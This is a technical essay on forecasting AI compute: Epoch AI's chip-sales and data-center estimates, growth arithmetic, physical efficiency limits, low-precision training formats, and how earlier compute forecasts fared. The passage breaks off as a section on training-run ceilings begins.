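In its sales data, Epoch AI counts a B300 as 2.53 H100s instead of 2.3, because most B300s go into GB300 racks, where Nvidia rates the same GPU as 10% faster. Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025, which count as 1.4 million of the 3.9 million H100-equivalents sold by all makers. Under a measure that gives each B300 a weight of 7.1, they would count as 3.8 million, and the world total for that quarter would be more than 60% higher.

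The conversion also hides how much of the growth comes from better chips. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the number of Nvidia GPUs sold fell by about 3%, but their combined 8-bit speed rose 2.85-fold. Most of the later GPUs had two dies, so the number of dies sold rose 1.8-fold, and the average speed per die rose about 1.6-fold. Part of the increase in speed per die came from sales of the H20, the slow chip for China, falling to almost nothing.

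A forecast in H100-equivalents therefore already includes improvements in speed. Multiplying it by a growth rate for speed per chip would count the same progress twice.

### Total sales and their growth

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that these chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice New York City's consumption. Epoch AI's newest total is 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025. Epoch AI also reports that the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million physical chips by then. The two totals are easy to confuse because they are nearly equal, which implies that the average chip was about as fast as an H100.

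Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales data extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median. The intervals for Nvidia, which supplies about two-thirds of the computing power, are much narrower. The two biggest revisions so far, to the TPU and Trainium estimates, each changed the world total by only about 5%, in opposite directions.

Epoch AI has published two growth rates that seem to conflict. Total computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), while the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

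Epoch AI got the 3.3 by fitting a line to quarterly sales, so both rates describe new additions rather than the installed stock. They differ because the longer period includes the surge of 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The stock grows at a different rate from additions for a while, but the two converge if additions keep growing steadily. Each year the stock is multiplied by

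1 + (additions during the year / stock at the start of the year)

If additions grow by a factor of g every year, the stock, which is the sum of all additions so far, approaches g/(g − 1) times the latest year's additions. Once this ratio settles, the stock also grows by a factor of g each year. With g = 2.5, the ratio settles at 1.67.

The table shows this in millions of H100-equivalents. The figures for 2023 and 2024 are sums of the quarterly estimates from January 2026, and the 2025 figures come from the newer total of 20.2 million. The last three rows assume that additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

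| Year | Additions | Growth of additions | Stock at year's end | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 | 4.6× | 1.6 | 5.6× |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 4.1× | 6.9 | 4.4× |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 2.5× | 20.2 | 2.9× |
| 2026, assumed | 33 | 2.5× | 54 | 2.6× |
| 2027, assumed | 83 | 2.5× | 137 | 2.6× |
| 2028, assumed | 208 | 2.5× | 345 | 2.5× |

The stock grew faster than additions in 2024 and 2025 because it was still small compared with each year's sales. Extrapolating its 4.4-fold growth in 2024 would have given 30 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 50% more than the estimate.

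The early growth rates are also somewhat too high. The data begin in 2022, so the stock leaves out every older chip. The data include sales by AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from 2024, and in the January data these companies account for about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of that year. Quarterly sales rose 7.9-fold over the previous twelve months with these companies included, but 5.9-fold for Nvidia and Google alone. The rate of 2.5 since 2024 doesn't have this problem, which is another reason to prefer it for forecasts.

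Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. But Epoch AI estimates that TPU shipments rose by about 65% in a single quarter, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, half of what all chipmakers together sold in the third quarter of 2025.

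### Retired chips and chips not yet running

The sales data don't subtract chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI thinks that a typical AI chip probably lasts three to six years. When sales grow quickly, retirements hardly matter, because most chips are new. If the stock grows by a factor g every year, the share of all chips ever sold that are more than L years old is

share older than L years = 1 / g^L

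With 2.5-fold annual growth, chips more than four years old make up only 2.6% of total computing power, and those more than three years old make up 6.4%. Even if owners had scrapped every chip sold before 2024, the stock at the end of 2025 would have been only 8% smaller.

Retirements would matter much more if growth slowed. At 30% a year, more than a third of all the computing power ever sold would be over four years old. Forecasters therefore need to model retirements if they expect chip sales to level off, but can nearly ignore them if they expect the current growth rate to continue. In older data, Nvidia's installed computing power grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019, and Epoch AI found that a generation of chips tends to contribute less than half of the total about four years after its introduction.

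The delay between sale and operation has a bigger effect at present. At the current growth rate, about a fifth of the chips sold are not yet running if the delay is three months, and more than a third if it is six months.

A constant delay between selling chips and running them would leave the growth rate of running capacity unchanged, but a lengthening delay would lower it. If the delay rose from three months to six over a year, running capacity would only double that year, while the stock of chips sold grew 2.5-fold. Sales figures would not show this slowdown. It could happen if buildings or power connections fell behind chip production, and the count of chips sold would then overstate usable compute.

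### Why capacity for agents grew faster

The total also depends on how the chips are used. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, over the past year, computing capacity measured by 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold, while capacity for running AI agents, measured by the Inference Performance Index, grew 4.6-fold. The average unit of 8-bit speed therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for agents (4.6 / 2.6).

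A simplified example shows how the mix of chips can cause this. By the index, a GB300 is worth about 25 H100s for agents' work, but it has only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed. Each H100-equivalent of GB300s is therefore worth about ten actual H100s for that work. Suppose the stock starts with 65 H100-equivalents of H100s and 35 of GB300s, which is close to Blackwell's share of all computing power sold by September 2025. This stock can do as much agent work as 65 + 350 = 415 H100s. If 160 H100-equivalents of GB300s are added over the next year, 8-bit capacity grows 2.6-fold, while capacity for agents' work grows 4.9-fold, to 415 + 1,600 = 2,015 H100s.

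In this example, the two measures would grow at nearly the same rate once almost all of the stock were GB300s. The faster growth of inference capacity is therefore partly temporary, like the jump in peak speed when tensor cores arrived. Inference capacity can pull ahead once more if Rubin or a later generation again improves memory and links more than arithmetic.

After five years, growth of 4.6-fold a year would give 17 times as much capacity as growth of 2.6-fold a year. Using the inference measure to forecast training compute, or FLOP/s to forecast how many agents the world can run, could therefore cause a larger error than miscounting the chips.

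### Who owns the chips, and where they are

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are easy to assign to an owner, but Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia has many customers.

Nvidia often reports what share of its data center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership divides Nvidia's chips in the same proportions, with a small adjustment for the lower prices these companies pay. If they provided half the revenue and paid 10% less per chip than everyone else, they would have received about 53% of the chips.

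The cloud companies rent many of their chips to AI labs and other customers, so the owner of a chip is often not its user. But because ownership is so concentrated, a forecast depends largely on a few companies' investment plans. If these five own 71% of the stock and buy chips in the same proportion, halving their orders would reduce worldwide additions to the stock by more than a third.

Epoch AI has also used customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where the chips are. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself.

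### Estimating a data center from outside

A large AI data center is hard to hide. Satellite images show the buildings going up, along with the cooling and electrical equipment outside them. Companies also need permits, and some announce how much power a site will use. Epoch AI combines this evidence to estimate each site's power capacity, and then converts power into chips:

H100-equivalents = power capacity / power per chip × H100s per chip

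A site with 1 gigawatt for chips, servers and network equipment could run about 478,000 GB200s at 2,090 watts each, equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. The same site could run only 690,000 actual H100s at 1,450 watts each. Misidentifying the chip could therefore change the compute estimate by a factor of about 1.75, even if the power estimate was correct.

Outsiders usually can't see which chips are inside a data center, so Epoch AI assumes the type that the company buys most, such as TPUs for Google. A few owners have disclosed the types and numbers of their chips, as SpaceXAI did for its two Colossus sites, and estimates for those sites are more reliable.

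For sites that set a record, Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time, and its dates to be within three months. For other sites, the ranges are a factor of 1.5 and six months. If the errors at 86 equally large sites were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the error in the total would typically be 3–4%. But a wrong assumption about the power or type of a common chip skews the estimates for many sites in the same direction, so the uncertainty in the total must be larger.

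### Record sites

The world's largest AI data center has changed several times since 2024:

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
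| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |

Epoch AI fitted a line to the record sites and found that their computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Because the records are few and uncertain, it also repeated the fit 1,000 times with random changes to the capacities and dates. The middle 90% of results were between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to take the record in July with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. Extrapolating from past records would not predict such a pause, but a survey of sites under construction can reveal it more than a year ahead.

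The record for power capacity has grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that it has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. Dividing the 3.3-fold annual growth in computing capacity by 2.3 gives a rise of about 43% a year in computing capacity per watt, close to the published trends for chips. This estimate is rough because the site with the most computing power is not always the one with the most electricity. The two doubling times are also rounded to whole months, so the rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 60%.

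### The longer record of supercomputers

Satellite-based estimates go back only a few years, but Pilz and colleagues collected a longer series from public reports of more than 500 AI supercomputers. The performance of the leading systems has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. Training GPT-3 took about two weeks in 2020 and would take less than two hours on Colossus.

Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter article about the study, reports that the number of chips per system grew 1.6-fold a year. Performance per chip also grew 1.6-fold a year, so performance per system grew about 2.5-fold. About half of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from buying more chips, which also takes more money and electricity. Performance per watt rose 1.34-fold a year, so the systems' power needs must have grown about 1.9-fold.

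The record sites have grown faster than this, but the two rates are not directly comparable. Pilz and colleagues measured 16-bit speed and followed a group of leading systems over six years. The record sites are single data centers measured by 8-bit speed, and the series begins in August 2024, during a construction boom. Because the series is so short and the simulated results vary so widely, the record sites are weak evidence that growth has permanently sped up.

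Public reports are also incomplete. A company may announce one supercomputer to impress investors and keep another secret, and the share of systems that are announced can change over time. Looking for construction sites reduces this problem because it depends less on what owners choose to publish.

### Comparing the two counts

At the end of March 2026, Epoch AI had located data centers with 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation. It compared them with the 20.2 million sold through 2025, allowing three months for installation, and concluded that its data covered 26% of the world's AI compute. If installation took six months, the comparison should use chips sold by September 2025, and coverage would be just under a third. Epoch AI has since expanded its search, and by September 2026 its data covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute, at 86 sites.

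The list of data centers therefore still left out more than half of the compute. Some of it must be in smaller data centers or outside the United States, where Epoch AI has searched less. Other chips may not have been installed yet because they lacked a building or a power connection. Only the chips in unlisted data centers are usable, and the gap between the two counts doesn't show how many of the missing chips those are.

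The two counts agree on growth. Colossus 1 had about 3% of the world's running compute when it became the largest site in September 2024, again allowing three months for installation, and New Carlisle had about the same share when it became the largest in December 2025. So the largest site grew about as fast as the total stock, even though the site estimates come mainly from power capacity and the estimate of the total comes from revenue. The two estimates are not completely independent, because Epoch AI uses sales data to decide which chips a site probably contains.

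The clearest disagreement was over Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million, partly from observations of two data centers Amazon built for Anthropic. In February 2026, Amazon said it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites add up to about 1 million chips, well within Amazon's total.

The error came from extrapolating from the two sites to chips elsewhere. In a later version of the calculation, Epoch AI assumed that the two sites held 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. Dividing the million chips observed at the two sites by the midpoints of both ranges gives a total of about 1.8 million, still well above Amazon's figure. If the site estimates are right, the two sites held nearly three-quarters of all Trainium2 chips. This case suggests that site estimates are most useful as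 a minimum, and that scaling them up to a world total requires separate evidence about chips at other sites.

Site counts show capacity before anyone buys the chips. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, counted more than 24 gigawatts at 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction, all due for delivery in 2027. Most were more than half finished and already had their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. The three work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a detailed version of the data. A finished building still needs chips, so the count gives an upper limit for those sites rather than a forecast of their computing power.

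For a single training run, the capacity of one site can be more relevant than the world total. A site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents could deliver about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, more than seven times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. But owners often divide a data center among several jobs, and they can link several campuses for one run. Epoch AI notes that such links are uncommon and have so far joined only systems smaller than the largest one, so the largest site is a reasonable guide to the biggest run a company could attempt today.

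## Physical limits on better chips

Sales figures and construction sites show how much computing power the world will have over the next year or two. Forecasts for the 2030s and 2040s also depend on how much better each chip can get. Physics limits how far a past trend can continue, but these limits don't determine when the trend will end, because progress can slow long before reaching them.

### How little energy an operation could take

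Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations per joule a conventional chip could ever perform. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all processors, including GPUs and TPUs. The estimate adds up two energy losses, from switching transistors and from charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

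The estimate of the first loss starts from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A transistor that used so little energy would make too many errors, so Ho and colleagues assume at least ten times as much.

The number of switches per operation is based on a simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. The circuit needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch each cycle, which gives a low estimate of 30. Real chips also need control circuits, so the range extends up to 3,000 switches per operation, with one wire charged per switch.

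| Input | Assumed range at the limit | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre | 2 |
| Wire length per transistor | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | about 240 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.7 |

If every input is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, switching and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Ho and colleagues drew the inputs at random many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

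The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² sixteen-bit operations per joule. The energy needed for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so Ho and colleagues divide their 4-bit limit by 16 to get a 16-bit limit. This limit is 207 times the H100's efficiency.

Real chips have gained less from using fewer bits per number than the square rule implies. The B300 is about 6 times as fast in 4-bit work as in 16-bit work, whereas the rule gives 16 times. Based on its rated power, it is therefore about 140-fold below the limit in 16-bit work and 370-fold below it in 4-bit work.

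A 207-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings. How long that would take depends on the trend. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of GPUs in 32-bit work, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found 1.57 years for the best Nvidia chips in 16-bit work. Starting from the H100 in 2022, chips would reach the limit in these years:

| Efficiency doubles every | Low limit (41-fold) | Central limit (207-fold) | High limit (1,040-fold) |
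|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 years | 2037 | 2043 | 2049 |
| 1.57 years | 2030 | 2034 | 2038 |

The low and high limits are one standard deviation from the centre. The slower trend fits recent chips better, because the faster one includes the one-time arrival of tensor cores. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data center can hold 40,000 of its new Rubin GPUs, each with a dense 16-bit speed of 4,000 trillion FLOP/s. The same site could hold about 64,000 H100s. The site's total 16-bit speed would rise only about 2.5-fold in four years, which is a doubling every three years.

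The estimate covers arithmetic but not memory. Reading one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so reading a byte takes about 40. A chip that writes text for a single user performs about one operation per byte it reads, and each operation takes only about 0.15 picojoules. More efficient arithmetic would therefore save almost no energy on that task.

An energy limit also caps how much computation a fixed budget can buy. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity pays for at most about 10²² sixteen-bit operations at the central limit, even if the chips are free. The H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per dollar of electricity. For now, though, electricity costs much less than the chips.

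### A projection from 2022

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 study by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, approached the limit through the size of transistors. They fitted a formula to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021:

log₁₀(speed) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

Speed here means 32-bit FLOP/s on a chip's ordinary units, or cores. Process size is the manufacturer's label, in nanometres, for a generation of transistors. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu extended the trends in process size and number of cores until transistors could shrink no further, probably between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. (A silicon atom is about 0.4 nanometres wide.) Their median forecast for reaching that limit was 2030. After that, designers could still add cores until about 2033 by using fewer transistors for each one. The resulting forecast was a maximum speed of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, reached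 between 2027 and 2035.

Rubin's ordinary units reach 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so a 2026 chip is already within the range where progress was predicted to end. The formula has been fairly accurate. It gives 0.94 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for Rubin if each of the chip's 224 processing blocks has 128 ordinary 32-bit units, as the H100's do. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu were too optimistic about the growth rate, expecting the speed of top GPUs to double every 2.7 years. The rise from the H100 to Rubin is equivalent to a doubling every 4.2 years. Rubin also has two dies, and each is no faster on its ordinary units than the H100's single die.

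Chips improved in ways the projection left out. Rubin's 16-bit tensor speed is four times the H100's. Nvidia increased the number of transistors per core from about 5 million in the H100 to about 12 million in Rubin, whereas Hobbhahn and Besiroglu expected it to fall. Many of the extra transistors presumably went to tensor cores.

The estimated ceiling also depends on which GPUs are in the trend. For the median GPU, the same method gives 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, although the physical limit should be the same for all GPUs. *predicting gpu performance*, a LessWrong discussion, explains that the original plan was to forecast speed per dollar, but prices were too hard to estimate. Speed per dollar would have been more useful to forecasters, because buyers can always add more chips.

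### The floor on number formats

A developer can move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers only once. After 4 bits, only two halvings remain, to 2 bits and then to 1.

The FP4 format on Nvidia's chips uses four bits per number, which already limits each number to only 15 values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Nvidia's NVFP4 version covers a wider range by giving every 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per number.

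Training in this 4-bit format works if parts of the model stay at higher precision. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model's loss, its error in predicting text, was up to about 1.5% higher by the end of training. It scored almost the same on a test of general knowledge (62.58% against 62.62%) but about three percentage points lower on coding. NVIDIA kept 16% of the main layers in 16 bits, along with the attention calculations, because training failed when every main layer used 4 bits.

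*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger run, in which NVIDIA trained a model with 550 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens. At three points, NVIDIA switched a copy of the model to 16 bits and continued training it. On average, the copies' loss was less than 0.4% lower than the original's. This difference may understate how much 4-bit training raises loss, since the copies had already done most of their learning in 4 bits.

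Better training methods have not removed the need for higher-precision layers. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best parts of earlier recipes. An 8-billion-weight model still became unstable after 300 billion tokens when all its main layers used 4 bits, but it finished a run of 1 trillion tokens when the last 15% of the network used 16 bits. The ranking of recipes settled only well after 150 billion tokens, so short experiments are weak evidence that even smaller formats would work in a large run.

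The layers that stay in 16 bits also reduce the benefit of each further halving of the number of bits. Suppose they account for 15% of the arithmetic. A chip that is four times as fast in 4-bit work as in 16-bit work would then finish 2.8 times as fast as if it did everything in 16 bits. Doubling the speed of the low-precision part again, with 2-bit numbers, would raise this to 3.9 times, a gain of 41% instead of 100%.

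Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* that part of the error from low-precision number formats remains however long training lasts. In their simplest example, the best value for a weight is 0.25, but the format allows only whole numbers. The weight keeps jumping between 0 and 1 during training, so the average error stays above the lowest the format allows. Other errors shrink in larger training runs, so this one matters more. If 4-bit arithmetic is 3 times and 8-bit arithmetic 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit, using 8 bits throughout is best by their formula for runs above about 5 × 10²² FLOP.

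Training Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a hundred times that threshold, yet NVIDIA still used mostly 4 bits. This conflict is hard to settle. Kim and colleagues extrapolated their threshold far beyond their largest experiments, which used only about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. NVIDIA's run shows that 4-bit training is possible at Nemotron's scale, but an 8-bit run on the same budget might have produced a better model.

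Attention has been harder to move to smaller number formats than the other layers. *Delta-Matching* (Tang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even 8-bit attention could ruin training. The damage was slight in a model with 569 million weights but severe in one with 1.67 billion. The paper traces it to a mismatch in rounding between the forward and backward passes, and correcting the mismatch brought the results back to the level of 16-bit attention. Some apparent limits on precision are therefore only flaws in the training method. The problem is still open at 4 bits. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (Hu, 2026) reports that every training run with certain attention values in 4 bits failed. With those values kept in 8 bits, a complete training step ran at most 1.14 times as fast as with 16-bit attention.

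Running a finished model at low precision is easier than training one that way. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of one model on 13 benchmark scores. The 4-bit version scored 0.15 percentage points lower on average. It matched the 16-bit version on one software repair test but scored 2.4 points lower on a test of working in a computer terminal.

Current GPUs have no units for 2-bit arithmetic, but *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) reports that custom software for 2-bit weights let an 8-billion-weight model generate 76 tokens per second, compared with 49 for a standard 16-bit program. Such formats appeal mainly because they save memory, since four 1-bit weights fit in the space of one 4-bit weight. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fits a formula in which each extra bit per weight adds less to a model's capacity than the one before. A large model with very few bits per weight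 can therefore be a good use of limited memory. This would help text generation, where memory is the bottleneck, much more than training.

### Larger packages and stacked memory

Chip makers can also put more silicon into each package. The machines that print circuits can expose only a limited area at a time, known as the reticle limit. Nvidia's dies have nearly reached this limit, with the H100's measuring 814 square millimetres. Blackwell therefore joins two dies, as does Rubin, whose dies Nvidia also describes as reticle-limited.

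Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, and the H100 has 80 billion. Half of that increase in doublings came from using two dies instead of one. The number of transistors per die only about doubled in four years, which is half the pace of Moore's law.

A second die barely changes the number of operations per joule, because it needs power too. Larger packages are also harder to make. Nvidia had planned to put four dies in its Rubin Ultra GPU but reportedly dropped that design over manufacturing concerns (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*).

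Stacked memory saves some energy because it shortens the wires. Sending a bit off a chip takes 1 to 10 picojoules, compared with about 0.6 to send it across the chip. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of stacked memory, and NVIDIA's product page lists a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second (Tom's Hardware gives 22). Even the lower figure is nearly six times the H100's. But this memory is expensive. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, memory per dollar of GPU price grew 9% a year, far more slowly than memory size. The per-dollar trend was about the same for GPUs with and without stacked memory.

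Designers could also stack the processors themselves. Epoch AI cites an estimate that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether such stacks succeed. But each added layer produces heat under the same surface, so the energy limit would become more pressing.

Better packaging can raise useful output much more than it raises efficiency per operation. Nvidia says a Rubin rack produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its Blackwell predecessor (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). For a 100-megawatt site, the gain over B200s is only about 1.6-fold in 16-bit speed and 3.5-fold in 8-bit speed, so the rest must come from other improvements, such as memory, links between chips and software. A forecaster who compares the tenfold gain with the 207-fold limit would wrongly conclude that chips had already achieved much of the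 possible gain.

### Failed predictions

Predictions of an end to chip progress have often been wrong. In the early 2000s, industry roadmaps predicted that leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when it is off, would dominate power consumption by the end of the decade. Manufacturers then adopted a new transistor shape, the FinFET, that leaks far less. By 2014, one study put leakage at under 2% of a processor's energy use. A 2005 paper estimated a limit of about 10 billion 64-bit FLOP/s per watt for the technology of the time, but the H100 reaches about 96 billion.

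Forecasters in both cases worked from the transistors of their day, and Ho and colleagues may have done the same in places. Their ranges for voltage and control circuits come from engineering judgement, which a new design could prove wrong. The thermodynamic part of their estimate is more certain. If wires used no energy and every switching input had its most favourable value, the limit would be about 10¹⁸ four-bit operations per joule, some 230 times the central estimate. The failed predictions are therefore a good reason to doubt the figure of 207, but they don't suggest that conventional chips can improve forever.

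Clock speeds have barely risen for many years. The energy efficiency of computers doubled every 1.5 years until 2000, but only every 2.7 years afterwards. Chips kept improving because designers added more parallel units, which also made GPUs so useful for AI.

### Other kinds of device

Ho and colleagues' limit applies only to irreversible computing, in which a chip turns nearly all the energy stored in a transistor or wire into heat each time it switches. A reversible chip would recover and reuse most of that energy. In principle, it could go below Landauer's limit, which applies only to erasing information. But designers would have to rebuild the circuits so that differences in signal delays don't interfere with energy recovery. A reversible chip also saves more energy only by switching more slowly, so it would need more silicon to do the same work in the same time.

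The model also excludes several other technologies. Sending data with light could reduce the energy lost in wires, but even eliminating that loss would raise the central limit only about fourfold, because the transistors would still use energy to switch. In-memory computing, which does arithmetic where the data are stored, would mainly save the energy used to move data to and from memory. The limit doesn't include that energy, so these savings would bring real chips closer to the limit without raising it.

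Epoch AI argued in 2022 that any replacement for conventional transistors would have to catch up with decades of investment, and that many alternatives also depend on making parts smaller. This argument is strong for the next ten years, when conventional chips probably still have room to improve. It is much weaker for the 2040s, because a slowdown in conventional chips would give companies more reason to invest in alternatives.

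## Forecasts of available compute and how they fared

Forecasters can extend past trends in prices and budgets, or estimate how many chips and how much electricity the industry will be able to supply. Forecasts of both kinds made between 2020 and 2025 are now old enough to check. Most were fairly close for 2025 and 2026, and those that missed usually predicted too little compute.

### Cotra's price-and-budget model

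In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. It estimated when developers would be able to afford to train an AI system that could transform the economy. The compute forecast multiplies two trends:

compute for the largest training run = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and assumed that this would double every 2.5 years. She also assumed that a developer would spend $1 billion on a single training run in 2025, and that this budget would double every two years until it reached 1% of American GDP. These inputs give 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest run of 2025. Grok 4, released that year, had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

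The match doesn't seem to come from two errors cancelling out. At 40% utilisation, training Grok 4 would have taken about 350 million H100-hours. At the rental prices Denain and Wu use, $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, it would have cost between $0.5 billion and $1.1 billion. The true cost could be higher if much of the compute went to reinforcement learning, which has lower utilisation.

With Cotra's inputs, training compute grows only 1.9-fold a year after 2025, reaching 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2030. Known training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and most of the difference comes from growth in spending. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic divides its compute as OpenAI did, with half for research and a tenth of that for final training runs, it now spends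 about $2 billion a year on those runs. Cotra's 2026 budget of $1.4 billion is still about the right size, but her budget grows 41% a year, while Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year.

### The largest supercomputer in 2030

Pilz and colleagues extrapolated trends in AI supercomputers. They started from xAI's Colossus, the largest known in March 2025, and applied the yearly growth rates they had measured since 2019: 2.5-fold for speed, 1.6-fold for the number of chips, 1.9-fold for hardware cost and 2.0-fold for power.

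The table compares Pilz and colleagues' projections with New Carlisle, Amazon's site for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion. Pilz and colleagues count only hardware costs, so the table leaves out about $11 billion for New Carlisle's buildings, based on the $10 billion per gigawatt they assume.

| | Projected for June 2026 | New Carlisle, mid-2026 | Projected for June 2030 |
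|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 700,000 | 20 million |
| Chips | 300,000 | about 1 million | 2 million |
| Power | 0.6 GW | 1.1 GW | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | about $24 billion | $200 billion |

New Carlisle was 40% faster than the projection, but it needed about 80% more power and 70% more money. Amazon got there with size rather than better chips. Its Trainium2 is only about two-thirds as fast as an H100 in Epoch AI's sales data, so it would take about a million of them to reach the site's estimated speed. (The true number is lower if Amazon has installed newer chips there.)

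Since then the largest site has moved further ahead of the projection. By November 2026 Epoch AI ranked SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center, with an expected capacity of 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than Pilz and colleagues projected for June 2027. Based on planned sites, the projections for the next few years also look achievable. Epoch AI lists Meta's planned Hyperion site as reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, while the projection for June of that year is 3 million. To reach 20 million by June 2030, the largest site's capacity would need to grow only about 2.1-fold a year from that of Colossus 2.

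The projection assumes that 2 million chips will equal 20 million H100s, so each must be ten times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit work, the measure that Pilz and colleagues use here. Rubin is four times as fast as an H100, so a machine of that size would need 5 million Rubin GPUs. It would draw about 12.5 gigawatts, at the 2.5 kilowatts per GPU implied by Nvidia's figures for a 100-megawatt site. To build it with 2 million chips, Nvidia or a competitor would have to improve on Rubin's speed by about 30% a year until 2030, which is within the range of recent trends.

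Pilz and colleagues considered power the most likely obstacle. They estimated that two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of the world's production in 2030, and technology companies were already announcing budgets on the scale of $200 billion. But the 9 gigawatts needed is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, far more than any known industrial site used. They expected companies to respond by spreading training runs over several sites.

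### Four ceilings on training runs

In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would lead to runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Its study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, estimated a separate ceiling for each of four constraints:

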